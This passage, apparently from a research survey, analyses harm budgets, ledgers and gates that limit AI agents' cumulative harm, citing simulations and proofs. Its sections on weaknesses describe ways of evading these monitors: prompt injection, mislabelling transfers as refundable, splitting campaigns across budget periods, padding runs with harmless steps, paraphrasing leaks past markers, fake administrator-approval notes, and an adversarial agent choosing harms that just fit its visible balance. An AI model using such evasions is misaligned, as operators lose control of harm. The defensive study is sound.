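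Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and that how often he would choose some word at other times doesn't show a difference in how he feels now. This objection matters less for the emails, where the harm is a false belief and a lost donation. They also object that the argument depends on harm building up. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. Every cigarette is then an identical choice, so a smoker whose preferences stay the same has no tipping point. According to standard theory, she should smoke all of them or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is perfectly rational to smoke a few and then quit.

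### A judgment on the whole series

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own view starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No single afternoon of work is necessary for finishing the book, so on any given afternoon it can seem reasonable to read the newspaper instead. But someone who reads the newspaper every afternoon never writes the book. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even if no single action in it is, and they call this top-down irrationality. The self-torturer has a vague project of living a life relatively free of pain. To carry it out, he must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, but no particular stopping point is required.

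They support this by comparing two cases. Barry has mild back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make it worse by an amount he can't detect. He should probably accept. The self-torturer, who is offered the same trade over and over, has to refuse at some point. So a step can be acceptable on its own even if it belongs to an unacceptable series.

The other variation is a self-torturer with amnesia. At each stage he has forgotten the earlier ones, believes his pain comes from an accident and has no reason to expect another offer. He turns the dial every time and ends up in agony, although each choice looks reasonable given what he knows. A monitor that evaluates each step without a record of the earlier ones can similarly approve every step while the total harm becomes severe.

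In run A, therefore, the charges alone can't determine where to stop. Suppose each email raises money for a good cause, and the operator values that at slightly more than the email's charge of 0.08. Every email then passes a test that weighs harm against benefit one step at a time, even the hundredth. The seventh email has the same charge as the first, but the budget of 0.5 stops it. That budget is a judgment about how much harm the whole run may do, and a designer can't derive it from the charges. A ledger with a budget therefore already contains part of what Tenenbaum and Raffman ask for.

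Not everyone accepts that projects are vague in this way. In *Do we Have Vague Projects?*, Chappell (2016) finds it strange to aim at a vague level of sufficiency when writing a book, and thinks our interest in avoiding pain is likewise a matter of degree. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman can't justify revising the theory of rational choice if vague projects are just more examples of the heap puzzle. He thinks their attempt to show otherwise fails for most such projects, including the self-torturer's. If these critics are right, exact charges exist in principle for run A. The operator still has to decide how much total harm to accept, and probably can't defend 0.5 over 0.45 or 0.55.

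A gate still needs an exact limit. Quinn's own solution, as Andreou describes it in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, is that the self-torturer should keep to a reasonable strategy he chose in advance, provided it correctly anticipated what would happen, including his later wish to take one more step. Tenenbaum and Raffman object to solutions of this kind. They see nothing irrational in planning to stop at 25 and stopping at 26 instead, if 26 is also acceptable.

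They seem right about that one extra step, but they describe a rational person who reliably stops in time without a rule. An operator who puts a gate around an agent can't assume the agent will do the same. Suppose reviewers agree that two exaggerated emails are tolerable and nine are not, but disagree about the numbers in between. The operator could reasonably set the limit anywhere from two to eight. But a gate that allows another email whenever it makes no noticeable difference will allow all ten, so the operator should choose the limit before the run and keep to it.

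## Adding up the charges under a fixed budget

The plain sum from runs A, B and C is easy to write as a formula. With charges c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₜ, and a budget of B, the gate lets step t run only if

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ ≤ B.

If no charge is negative, a run that ends within the budget was within it at every earlier step. With refunds, a run can exceed the budget and still end within it, so the limit has to hold at every step. The real harm can still exceed the budget even if the total charge does not, depending on how the harms combine and how well the charges reflect them.

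### Reserving a charge before the step runs

A gate that records each charge after the step has run cannot block the step that crosses the limit. *Token Budgets* (2026) tests this with money in place of harm. A gateway tracked spending on calls to a language model, but it received the cost of each call only when the call returned, so it could block only the next one. On average, it overspent by the cost of the call that crossed the limit. With ten small emails this would be a minor flaw, but in run B the step that crosses the limit is the deletion of the database, and the gate would not prevent it.

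Late recording also fails when several agents share a budget. Suppose the balance is 0.40, the budget is 0.5, and two agents each propose a step at the same moment, each with a charge of 0.08. Either step alone would bring the balance to 0.48. If the gate checks both steps before recording either charge, it lets both run, and the balance ends at 0.56, over the budget.

The ledger that Mohammadi designed avoids both problems by reserving the charge first:

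1. A pricing service outside the agent's control works out the charge.
2. The gate adds it to everything already spent or reserved, and compares the result with the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole organisation.
3. If any of these budgets is too small, the gate refuses the step. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all of them at once, so that no other step can use the same room.
4. When the step runs, the ledger turns the reservation into a permanent entry. If the agent abandons the step, the ledger releases the reservation.

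Sometimes nobody knows whether a step ran. For example, a payment request may time out after the bank has already paid. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for limiting agents' use of computing resources, releases a reservation only if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. The same rule makes sense for harm, because otherwise an agent could avoid charges by causing timeouts.

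When a plan must reserve budget also matters. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, considers an agent that has several helpers draft solutions in a sandbox and then carries out only the best one. Charging each draft when a helper starts it uses up budget on drafts that never leave the sandbox. In a simulation with a budget of 0.05 and a charge of 0.01, this allowed at most 5 drafts. Charging only the executed draft made it worth producing 14, and the average value of the result, after a deduction for drafting, rose by 5.75%. This holds only if the sandbox blocks the harm. If reading a private file is itself a harm, the read needs its own charge.

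### When the sum is a safe bound

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the harm that each step does alone, and H the harm that all n steps do together. Suppose that

- each charge is at least the harm its step does alone, so cᵢ ≥ hᵢ, and
- the steps together do no more harm than the sum of their separate harms, so H ≤ h₁ + … + hₙ.

Then

H ≤ h₁ + … + hₙ ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B,

and the real harm is within the budget. This covers additive and subadditive harm.

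When harm is subadditive, the sum is safe but too strict. If an agent emails the same customer list to the same outsider twice, and the ledger charges, say, 0.3 each time, a budget of 0.5 blocks the second email even though the outsider already has the list.

When harm is superadditive, the budget doesn't bound the total harm. Suppose an encrypted file and its password each do zero harm alone, but do harm M together. The balance after both messages is still zero, so no budget above zero would have stopped the run, however large M is. Checking that every pair of steps is harmless isn't enough either, because a key in three parts may be useless until somebody has all three.

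A designer who knows how much harm steps can do in combination could still use a sum, with a safety factor. If the steps together never cause more harm than k times the sum of their charges, a budget of B/k keeps the harm within B. But in run C the charges add up to 0.12 and the harm is 0.90, so k is at least 7.5. The budget would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.067 or less, which would stop run A before its first email. Charges that depend on earlier steps are usually a better remedy. A ledger that never falls can also provide guarantees without being a sum.

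### When the harm is uncertain

The proof assumes that the harm of a step is known, but before the step runs, at best its probability is known. Zhang and colleagues' CASEL gate uses an expected charge of p × c, where p is the probability that the step is wrong and c is the harm if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A payment with a 10% chance of going to the wrong account, and a harm of 0.5 if it does, has an expected charge of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

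If harm is additive, expected charges add up even when the failures are connected. Suppose two payments each have a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $100 for each and $200 in total, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, both payments fail 1% of the time. If one outdated address list would cause both failures, both payments fail 10% of the time and otherwise neither does, so losing the full $2,000 is ten times as likely. A budget for expected harm therefore limits the average over many runs, but any single run can still go far over it.

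Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Suppose that whenever the gate runs a step directly, the charge is at least the step's true expected harm, given all the information the gate has at that moment. Suppose also that the charges for these steps never total more than B. Then the expected harm from these steps is at most B. The proof replaces each step's expected harm with its charge. This cannot lower the total, and the charges total at most B in every run.

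The premise about the charges is hard to meet. A good estimate of risk is normally calibrated, which means that about a tenth of the steps with an estimated 10% chance of failure do fail. Some of those steps may have a true chance of 5% and others 15%, so the charge is too low for the riskier ones. In the CASEL simulation, the charge was too low for 54% of the steps that ran directly. The errors mostly cancelled out, and harm from these steps exceeded a budget of 0.08 by 2% and a budget of 0.04 by 10%. But the ledger left out the harm that remained after the gate verified a step, tried it in a sandbox or sent it to a human, and this was about half of the total harm.

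Wang proves the matching result for catastrophes, where the budget is a probability. Each step gets an allowance at least as large as its chance of causing a catastrophe, given everything that led the agent to propose it. If the allowances in a run never total more than 5%, the chance of any catastrophe in the run is at most 5%. Again, this holds however the steps depend on each other, because the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances.

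Wang's counterexample shows how calibrated charges can fail here. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that reports 1% for every proposal is right on average. But if the agent asks for permission only in difficult cases, and those are the risky half, every step that reaches the gate has a 2% chance. A budget of 5% lets five of them through, with a combined chance of catastrophe of nearly 10% if they are independent. So an operator needs to test charges on the steps that actually reach the gate.

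A probability budget also helps when agents can pass authority to other agents. In Wang's model, each agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and hands authority to a random number of others. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the chain is 1.2% if that number averages 0.6, 9.7% if it averages 1, and 51.9% if it averages 1.4. Making each agent 500 times safer hardly changes the 51.9% figure, because the chain may go on forever. A budget that the agents share and can't copy ends the chain whatever the average is.

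#### Charging for bad outcomes

Some ledgers charge for a bad outcome instead of the average one. Mohammadi uses the 95th percentile, which is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. The sum of these charges can be too low. Suppose two orders each have a 4% chance of losing $100,000. Each loses nothing 96% of the time, so the ledger charges $0 for each. If they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%. That is more than 5%, so the 95th percentile for the pair is $100,000.

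Mohammadi notes this weakness and points out that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, doesn't have it. With that measure, the charge would be $80,000 for each order, or $160,000 in total, which is more than the expected shortfall of the two orders together, $103,200.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a similar gate in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*. It samples several possible results of a proposed step, scores the harm of each, and averages the worst of them, giving the most weight to the very worst. The step runs only if this average fits in the remaining budget. If it doesn't, the agent has to propose a different action, and after a few failed attempts the gate ends the run with a safe reply.

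Pan and colleagues tested the gate against attackers who put malicious instructions into the agent's prompt. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the attacks succeeded 48% of the time. The success rate rose to 78% when the gate used the overall average instead of the worst cases, and to 81% without the shared budget.

The last figure probably isn't strong evidence for keeping a running total, because removing the budget seems to have switched the gate off. For another model, Llama3-70B, attacks succeeded 87.75% of the time without the budget, exactly as often as with no defence at all. Measuring what the running total contributes would require replacing it with a separate limit for each step.

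### Letting the agent see the balance

A gate can stop an agent at the limit, but the agent can't save budget for a step it will need later unless it can see how much is left. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning have worked on this problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The constrained version also gives actions a separate score, called a cost, and caps the total, usually as an average over many runs.

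An example in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) shows the problem with an average cap. At each step the agent can take one point and continue, or stop, and its total should be at most 1. If the cap applies only to the average across runs and the agent can't see its total, its best policy is roughly to toss a coin at each step to decide whether to stop. Half of the runs then end with no points and a quarter end with two or more. An agent that sees its total can take one point and then stop in every run.

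*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, the information the agent uses to choose its next action. The remaining budget starts at the full amount and shrinks with each cost. Costs are never negative, so a run that goes over the budget stays over it, and from then on the agent receives a large penalty instead of its usual reward. With an infinite penalty, an agent that avoids it stays within the budget with probability one. Training needs a finite penalty, so the guarantee is only approximate.

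On a simulated pendulum, every test run with this method stayed within the budget, while some runs using standard methods with an average cap went over it. On a harder robot navigation task, a few runs with this method still went over. When Sootla and colleagues trained an agent on a double pendulum without showing it the remaining budget, it left much of the budget unused and did worse at its task. The method doesn't prevent the agent from going over budget during training, which matters if the agent trains in the real world.

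Moghimi and Ávila Pires later objected that Sauté RL penalises a tiny breach as much as a huge one, so the agent learns little about which breaches are worse. They penalise only the amount by which a run exceeds the budget. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, 9.4% of their agent's runs exceeded a budget of 25, compared with 36.4% for a version with a cap on the average. The runs that exceeded the budget had an average total charge of 31 instead of 46, and the agent earned almost as much reward overall (33.3 against 34.0). They trained the agent on many different budgets, so an operator can change the budget without retraining it. A version trained for one budget exceeded it in only 0.7% of runs, but earned less reward.

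Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study agents that run indefinitely. Their penalty depends on the accumulated violation, and they limit how much any one step can add to it. They prove that the total violation after T steps grows no faster than roughly the square root of T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. This is useful for limiting something like power consumption, but it isn't enough for a harm budget, because the total can keep growing.

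Another approach, in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), uses the remaining budget to rule out actions before the agent chooses one. This can help when a step fits within the budget but commits the agent to later charges that don't. For example, taking a website offline may use little of the budget, but the agent will also need enough left to bring it back.

The gate is still needed, because even the agent that knew its budget exceeded it in almost one run in ten. The obvious way to tell a language-model agent its budget is to put the remaining balance in its prompt. This could help it plan, but an agent working against its operator could use the same number to choose harms that just fit within it.

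### The irreversibility budget in simulation

Mohammadi's simulation of fifty purchasing agents compares a summed budget with checks on single orders. Each run lasts 1,000 time steps, including a 50-step price alert. At each step, an agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in calm periods and a 5% chance during the alert, so the fifty agents together propose about 24 orders in calm periods and 125 during the alert. A typical order is about $15,000, and the organisation can recover 75% of its value on average. The $250,000 limit applies to the part it can't recover.

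The gap between the two methods grows with the number of agents. Checks on single orders were enough with ten agents, but with those checks average losses reached 2.4 times the limit with fifty agents, 9.7 times with two hundred and 48 times with a thousand. With the shared budget, losses stayed at about 0.48 times the limit for every fleet size. None of the 300 shared-budget runs with fifty agents exceeded the limit, so the true rate of exceeding it is probably below 1.3%.

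The figure of 0.48 comes from how the ledger sets its charges. It charges 52% of each order's value because the share that the organisation can't recover stays below 52% in 95% of cases. That share averages only 25%, so when the ledger is full, real losses are about 0.25/0.52, or 0.48, of the budget. This margin protects the organisation as long as good and bad orders average out.

The budget improves safety but also refuses some routine orders. It let through all the routine orders before the alert, but only 14% of the orders during it. Once the budget was used up, routine orders had to wait until the operator refilled it, so an attacker could block them by using up the budget on purpose. With one rogue workflow in the fleet, giving each workflow its own smaller budget raised the share of an innocent workflow's orders that went through from 48% to 89%. Letting a human authority approve up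 to 50 extra orders brought routine work after the alert back to 93%, but added $75,000 of exposure, which was recorded as approved.

The 52% charge also limited an attacker who split up a $1.5 million transfer. Only $459,000 got past the ledger, because the charge on it, about $239,000, used up almost the whole budget. A separate cap on each agent's share cut that amount to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together.

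#### Declared charges and real losses

The ledger's guarantee covers only the declared charges, and real losses can still exceed the limit if the charges are wrong. Mohammadi measured how often this happens when the charges or the budget are off:

| Change to the simulation | Runs in which real losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Charges set at half the correct amount | 32% |
| Budget set at twice the tolerated loss | 33% |
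| Attackers label final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The price alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Same, but the ledger raises its charges five time steps into the alert | 39% |

Halving every charge is the same change as doubling the budget, so it makes sense that the results nearly match. Overcharging is easier to notice than undercharging. When the charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed value went through, and an operator would soon hear complaints.

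Charging less for refundable orders lets the ledger approve 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value would, but it also let attackers move $1.0 million by mislabelling transfers as refundable orders. Mohammadi's remedy is for the ledger to work out each action's type itself, from the tool and the request, and to charge anything it can't identify at the highest rate that could apply.

Falling recovery is a harder problem. During the alert, the average loss on an order is 75% of its value, but the ledger still charges 52%. If alert orders filled the whole budget, the expected loss would be 1.44 times the limit. The charges fail because they are correct for a calm market but far too low for this one. The usual explanation is that they wrongly assume independent losses, but expected harms can be added correctly even when losses are dependent. Zhang and colleagues and Wang both rely on the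 premise that a charge takes account of what has already happened, and these charges don't. Correcting the charges after a delay of ten time steps gave results no better than leaving them uncorrected.

Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks to see whether shared triggers are realistic. When agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them took the same kind of outside action. This is good evidence that agents will act together, but not that the losses from their actions also get worse together, which the 59% depends on.

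If the operator resets the budget at regular intervals, an attacker can also spread a campaign across several periods. In a test with three periods, an attacker who did this got 72% of a planned campaign through without exceeding the budget in any period. Adding a long-term ledger with a limit of 1.5 times the tolerated loss either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

### A simulation in which a budget increased harm

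Zhang and colleagues expected a budget to improve CASEL but found that it made CASEL worse. Their simulated agent takes 20 steps per run, of which 58% only read data, 28% are reversible and 14% are irreversible. The gate can run a step directly or apply one of three kinds of scrutiny. In the simulation, verifying a step removes 58% of its risk, a sandbox removes 85% and human approval removes 96%, and the more effective options use more computing.

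Without a budget, the gate compares the risk of each step with the effort of checking it. With a budget, it also adds up the expected harm from steps it runs directly, and once the total reaches the budget, any further step has to go through some kind of scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues adjusted both versions to use the same amount of computing.

| | No budget | Budget of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a serious failure | 7.02% | 11.82% |
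| Average harm per run | 0.123 | 0.167 |
| Steps run directly | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Steps sent for human approval | 8.7% | 4.3% |

The version with a budget checked more steps but prevented less harm. Once the ledger is full, the gate has to check whatever step comes next, even a trivial one near the end of the run. Suppose a late step has an expected harm of 0.001 and an earlier one had 0.05. Checking the late step prevents 0.0006 of harm, while checking the earlier one would have prevented 0.029 with the same computing. Because total computing is fixed, checks on minor late steps replace stronger checks on dangerous ones.

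This doesn't contradict the purchasing simulation, because the two budgets do different things. Mohammadi's gate refuses an order when the ledger is full, and a refused order can't lose money. CASEL only checks a step when its ledger is full, so the step may still run. Mohammadi also doesn't hold the amount of intervention constant. His gate refuses 86% of the orders during the alert, while CASEL's extra checks must fit within a fixed allowance.

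The baselines also differ in quality. Mohammadi compares his budget with a cap on single orders, which approves everything, while Zhang and colleagues compare theirs with a rule that is already good at finding dangerous steps.

Finally, the harm is spread differently across steps. Purchasing losses build up from many similar orders, as in run A. Zhang and colleagues count a run as seriously harmful if at least one failed step has a consequence of 0.45 or more. That is closer to run B, where a running total adds nothing to a check on single steps. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the budget also raised the average total harm per run.

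An operator could act on both results by checking riskier steps more closely and using the budget only to decide when the run must stop. Neither simulation tests that combination. Zhang and colleagues also assumed values for how well each kind of check works, and the amount of harm depends heavily on those values. When they made every check half as effective, the rate of serious failures without a budget rose from 7% to 21%.

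## What can be proved about a ledger that never goes down

Simulations show how a budget performs under assumed conditions. If the balance can never fall, a designer can also prove two limits. The first is that the balance stays within the budget in every run, provided the gate has each step's charge before the step runs. The second requires only records of past runs, but it limits the average harm in a new run, not the harm in every run.

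### A limit that stopping can enforce

Computer scientists who verify programs distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions. A requirement is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, so the breach happens at an identifiable step.

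A budget on a balance that never goes down is a safety property. In run A, the first seven emails would be enough to show that the run has broken its budget, and no later step could bring the balance back down. By contrast, "the agent must bring the website back online" is a liveness property. No initial part of a run can prove a breach, because the agent could still restore the site however long it has been down.

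If the ledger allowed refunds, a limit on the balance after every step would still be a safety property, but a limit on the final balance alone would not.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that monitor a program and terminate it when its next step would break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, because they have no information about future steps. If a prefix of a run is acceptable only when a later step makes up for it, the mechanism has to forbid that prefix, since the program might end before the later step.

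One of Schneider's example policies, which forbids sending any message after reading a file, would stop run C. To enforce it, the gate needs a single flag that changes from 0 to 1 at the first file read and never changes back. Once the flag is 1, the gate blocks every message. The flag is already a small monotone ledger. The policy also blocks an email about a public file, and it fails if the agent can send messages in a way the designer forgot to list.

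*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents, with a gate that can refuse one step and let the run continue. The gate enforces a property if it lets no breach through and never interferes with a run that complies. Ray proves that if the gate gets correct answers to every factual question the policy depends on, it can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable prefixes its memory can recognise.

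A daily cap on transfers to each recipient passes this test. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of *v* only if the amount already sent plus *v* is within the cap. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't pass, because the gate can't take back a payment, and blocking it would interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

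A gate that blocks wrong actions can't make an agent take the right ones. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes this point about a gate that refuses bookings, where the remaining failures are omissions. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative within the turn limit after a verifier blocked their actions.

Rules are also easier to check before deployment if their counters only rise. An operator may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a badly written rule might never apply. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so the question is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will halt. An algorithm can always answer it if the counters only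 rise and the rules compare them only with fixed caps. Once a counter has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so there are only finitely many cases to check.

### Harm the gate can observe but not prevent

Some safety properties can't be enforced by any gate. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A breach is detectable at a definite moment, but the gate can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing.

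*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the events a gate can control from those it can only observe. A gate can enforce a limit only if it always controls the event that completes a breach. For example, a gate that controls logins can block them for three time units after a failure. But it can't guarantee that every request leads to a delivery within three time units, because a clock tick completes that breach and the gate can't stop the clock.

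The same problem arises when harm grows while the agent does nothing. Suppose a website earns $100 a minute, the budget is $5,000, and the agent takes the site offline. After 50 minutes the outage has used up the whole budget, and stopping the agent only makes the outage longer. To enforce the limit, the gate must act before the site goes offline and charge for the longest outage that could follow.

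These results also assume that the gate has the correct charge for each action. That is realistic for a bank transfer, but a classifier can misjudge whether an email contains private data. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current runtime monitors for agents give guarantees for only one step or a short horizon. If the classifier is imperfect, a guarantee for whole runs has to be statistical.

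### Choosing a stopping threshold from past runs

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides a method for any system with a setting that makes it more or less cautious, as long as more caution never increases the loss. The method tries the settings on past cases, adds a small correction, and picks the least cautious setting that meets a chosen target. The expected loss in a new case is then at most the target. In one test, the system marked polyps in medical images, and the target was to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. It missed 9.87% on average over 1,000 random splits of the data.

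*G-CARB* (Yu and colleagues, October 2026) applies this to agents. The setting is the gate's threshold, and the loss is a harm ledger's balance when the run stops.

Their experiments use the yes-or-no ledger, whose balance goes to 1 at the first harmful event and stays there. Their definition of a harm ledger also allows any balance from 0 to 1 that is calculated from the flags, starts at 0 and never falls as the prefix grows.

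The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the ledger, the list of possible thresholds, and a scorer that gives each proposed step a risk score from 0 to 1. The scorer may use the history and the proposal, but not the result of the proposed step.
2. Record *n* runs without a gate.
3. Replay every recorded run at every threshold λ. Follow the run until a proposal scores above λ, stop just before it, and note the balance at that point, Lᵢ(λ) for run *i*.
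4. For each threshold, calculate (1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1).
5. Use the highest threshold for which the result is at most the target, α.

The lowest threshold on the list blocks every step, so the balance under it is always zero. Replaying doesn't require calling the agent's language model again.

Suppose there are 99 past runs and the target is 5%. If *k* of them contain harm before the stop, the formula gives (1 + k)/100, so *k* can be at most 4. With invented results for five thresholds:

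| Threshold | Past runs with harm before the stop | Result of the formula | Meets the 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 5 | 6% | No |
| 0.9 | 12 | 13% | No |

The gate uses 0.6. The extra 1 in the formula counts the new run as harmful, as a precaution. This limits how strict the target can be, because even a perfect record of n runs gives 1/(n + 1). With 99 past runs the lowest target is 1%, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs. If an operator would accept a catastrophe in at most one run in a million, the method would need about a million recorded runs.

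### Where the proof uses monotonicity

The same example shows why the guarantee holds. If the 99 past runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, then the new run is equally likely to be any of the 100.

Someone who could see all 100 runs, including the new one, could find the highest threshold, λ*, at which at most 5 of them contain harm. This threshold doesn't depend on which run is the new one, so the new run has at most a 5% chance of containing harm at λ*.

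The operator sees only 99 runs and picks a threshold at which at most 4 of them contain harm. The new run can add at most one more harmful run, which makes at most 5 out of 100. So the operator's threshold meets the condition for λ*, and since λ* is the highest threshold that does, the operator's can't be higher.

The last step of the proof uses monotonicity, meaning that the balance never falls as a run gets longer. A lower threshold stops a run at the same point or earlier, so the new run has no more harm at the operator's threshold than at λ*, and its chance of harm is also at most 5%. If the balance could fall, stopping earlier might end the run before a repair, and the guarantee could fail.

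The proof assumes nothing about the steps within a run, which can depend on each other in any way. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for whole trajectories, also without assuming independent steps. Controlling the risk at each step separately requires more data. As Ray explains, keeping the chance of a breach below 5% over 20 steps this way means missing at most 5%/20, or 0.25%, of violations at each step. By the same formula, that takes at least 399 examples of violations, whereas a 5% target for whole runs needs 19 recorded runs.

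The replay depends on the gate not affecting the agent until it stops the run. If the gate warns the agent or lets it try something else, the agent may do things that appear in none of the recorded runs. Ray tested gates that block a step and let the run continue, on 389 tasks with and without the gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 only when it was present. With a more lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22, so new successful attacks offset most of the ones it prevented.

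### The AgentDojo experiment

Yu and colleagues tested their method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary task while tool results may contain planted instructions. For each of two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, they recorded 984 runs without a gate. The ledger registered harm in 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 runs and 22.5% of the Qwen3 runs. They then randomly split each model's runs into 492 for choosing the threshold and 492 for testing it, and repeated this 200 times.

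The main question was how much of the history to give the scorer. G-CARB builds a graph that links records with shared identifiers or matching text. If the proposed step could send private data out, the scorer receives only the records on a path from a private source to that step. One comparison gate gave the scorer the full history, and another gave it as many records as G-CARB did but chose the earlier ones at random.

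The graph did better than the full history. For Qwen2.5 with a 5% target, it stopped 16 percentage points fewer runs and completed 10 points more tasks. But random records did about as well as the graph. At the 5% target, the average harm was the same to three decimal places for both models, and the share of runs stopped differed by at most 0.3 points. The results with random records were:

| Model | Target | Test runs with harm | Runs stopped | Tasks completed before any stop |
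|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | No gate | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

Random records probably worked because of how the scorer calculates risk. It adds fixed amounts to the risk score for features of the records it receives. For example, it adds risk for any earlier private record, even one unrelated to the proposed step. Removing records at random removes some of these additions, which prevents some unnecessary stops. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this scorer works better with less history, but not that the graph finds the right records.

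The evidence for the graph comes from another test, which added 240 harmless runs to the 80 constructed leaks. Every gate stopped all the leaks. The gate with the graph stopped none of the harmless runs, while the one with the full history stopped a third and the one with random records stopped two thirds.

Average harm stayed below the target throughout, as the theorem predicts, but for Qwen3 the 5% target left almost no completed work. The theorem can't rule this out, because a gate that blocks everything also meets the target. Ray ran into the same problem when calibrating 23 models to recognise harmful instructions. With a 5% target, every model blocked everything.

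A small live test by Yu and colleagues also suggests that the gate isn't very selective. With Qwen2.5 and a 5% target, it stopped 22 of 48 runs with planted instructions and 7 of 16 without them, nearly the same rate. They ran this test to check the software, and 16 runs are too few to measure the second rate precisely.

### How harmless steps can hide a harmful one

Some methods limit the share of harmful actions instead of the share of harmful runs. *CORA* (2026), a gate for agents that operate mobile phones, lets a user require that on average at most 1% of the actions it executes are harmful. Even at that limit, if each action has an independent 1% chance of doing harm, a run of 20 actions has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful action.

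Dividing by the number of steps also lets an agent lower the result by adding harmless steps. If an agent leaks a file in a run of 20 steps, 5% of its steps are harmful. If it first lists 80 harmless files, the figure drops to 1%, although the leak is the same. Yu and colleagues prove that such padding can hide almost any amount of harm. With a 5% limit and runs of at least 20 steps, every run can be within the limit even if nine in ten end in a leak.

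The same effect appeared on AgentDojo with a gate calibrated on the share of harmful steps. For Qwen2.5 with a 5% limit, an average of only 2.7% of steps counted as harmful, but 13.3% of runs contained harm, the same as with no gate. For Qwen3 with a 10% limit, 4.4% of steps and 22.5% of runs were harmful, again the same as with no gate. This gate also had less evidence than the others, since its only input was the current proposal. But the low step rates show that the gate could stay within its limit while blocking little.

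Harmless steps lower the rate, so it isn't monotone. To apply conformal risk control anyway, Yu and colleagues replaced it with the highest rate at any threshold up to the current one. This prevents an agent from diluting a harm with later steps, but not with earlier ones. A plain sum has neither problem, because steps with a charge of zero don't change it.

Averaging can hide harm even within one step. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows this for the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient, the account and the message text. The average risk over all fields can be within the budget while the recipient field is far over its own limit. The paper's remedy is to give each type of field its own threshold and budget.

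### What the average doesn't cover

The 5% in the guarantee comes from a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that averages over both the new case and the past cases that determine the threshold. But an operator usually chooses a threshold once and keeps it for thousands of runs. If the past runs happened to be unusually harmless, the threshold is too high for every later run.

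The size of this effect is easy to calculate if runs are independent, harm without a gate is common, and the possible thresholds are close together. With a 5% target and 99 past runs, the chosen threshold has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of having a true harm rate above 8%. With 999 past runs, that chance is below 1 in 1,000, so collecting many more runs than the minimum is worthwhile.

A stronger guarantee covers the whole sequence of decisions. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) develops one for language models that choose which questions to answer. In 20 tests on medical questions, the method's running error rate never exceeded any of three targets. With a fixed threshold, the error rate exceeded a 20% target in all 20 tests.

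Attackers can also break the assumption that new runs resemble past ones. Ray modified the judging models' input by adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval. For 8 of 11 models, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A threshold calibrated on runs without such notes does not protect against this.

The guarantee also covers only events the designer declared in advance. In the AgentDojo ledger, private data counts as leaked if an exact marker from a private source reappears in an outgoing message or payment. An agent that paraphrases the data may therefore leak it without setting any flag, and the run then counts as harmless both when the operator chooses the threshold and when they test it. Yu and colleagues say nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors.

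### What a yes-or-no ledger leaves out

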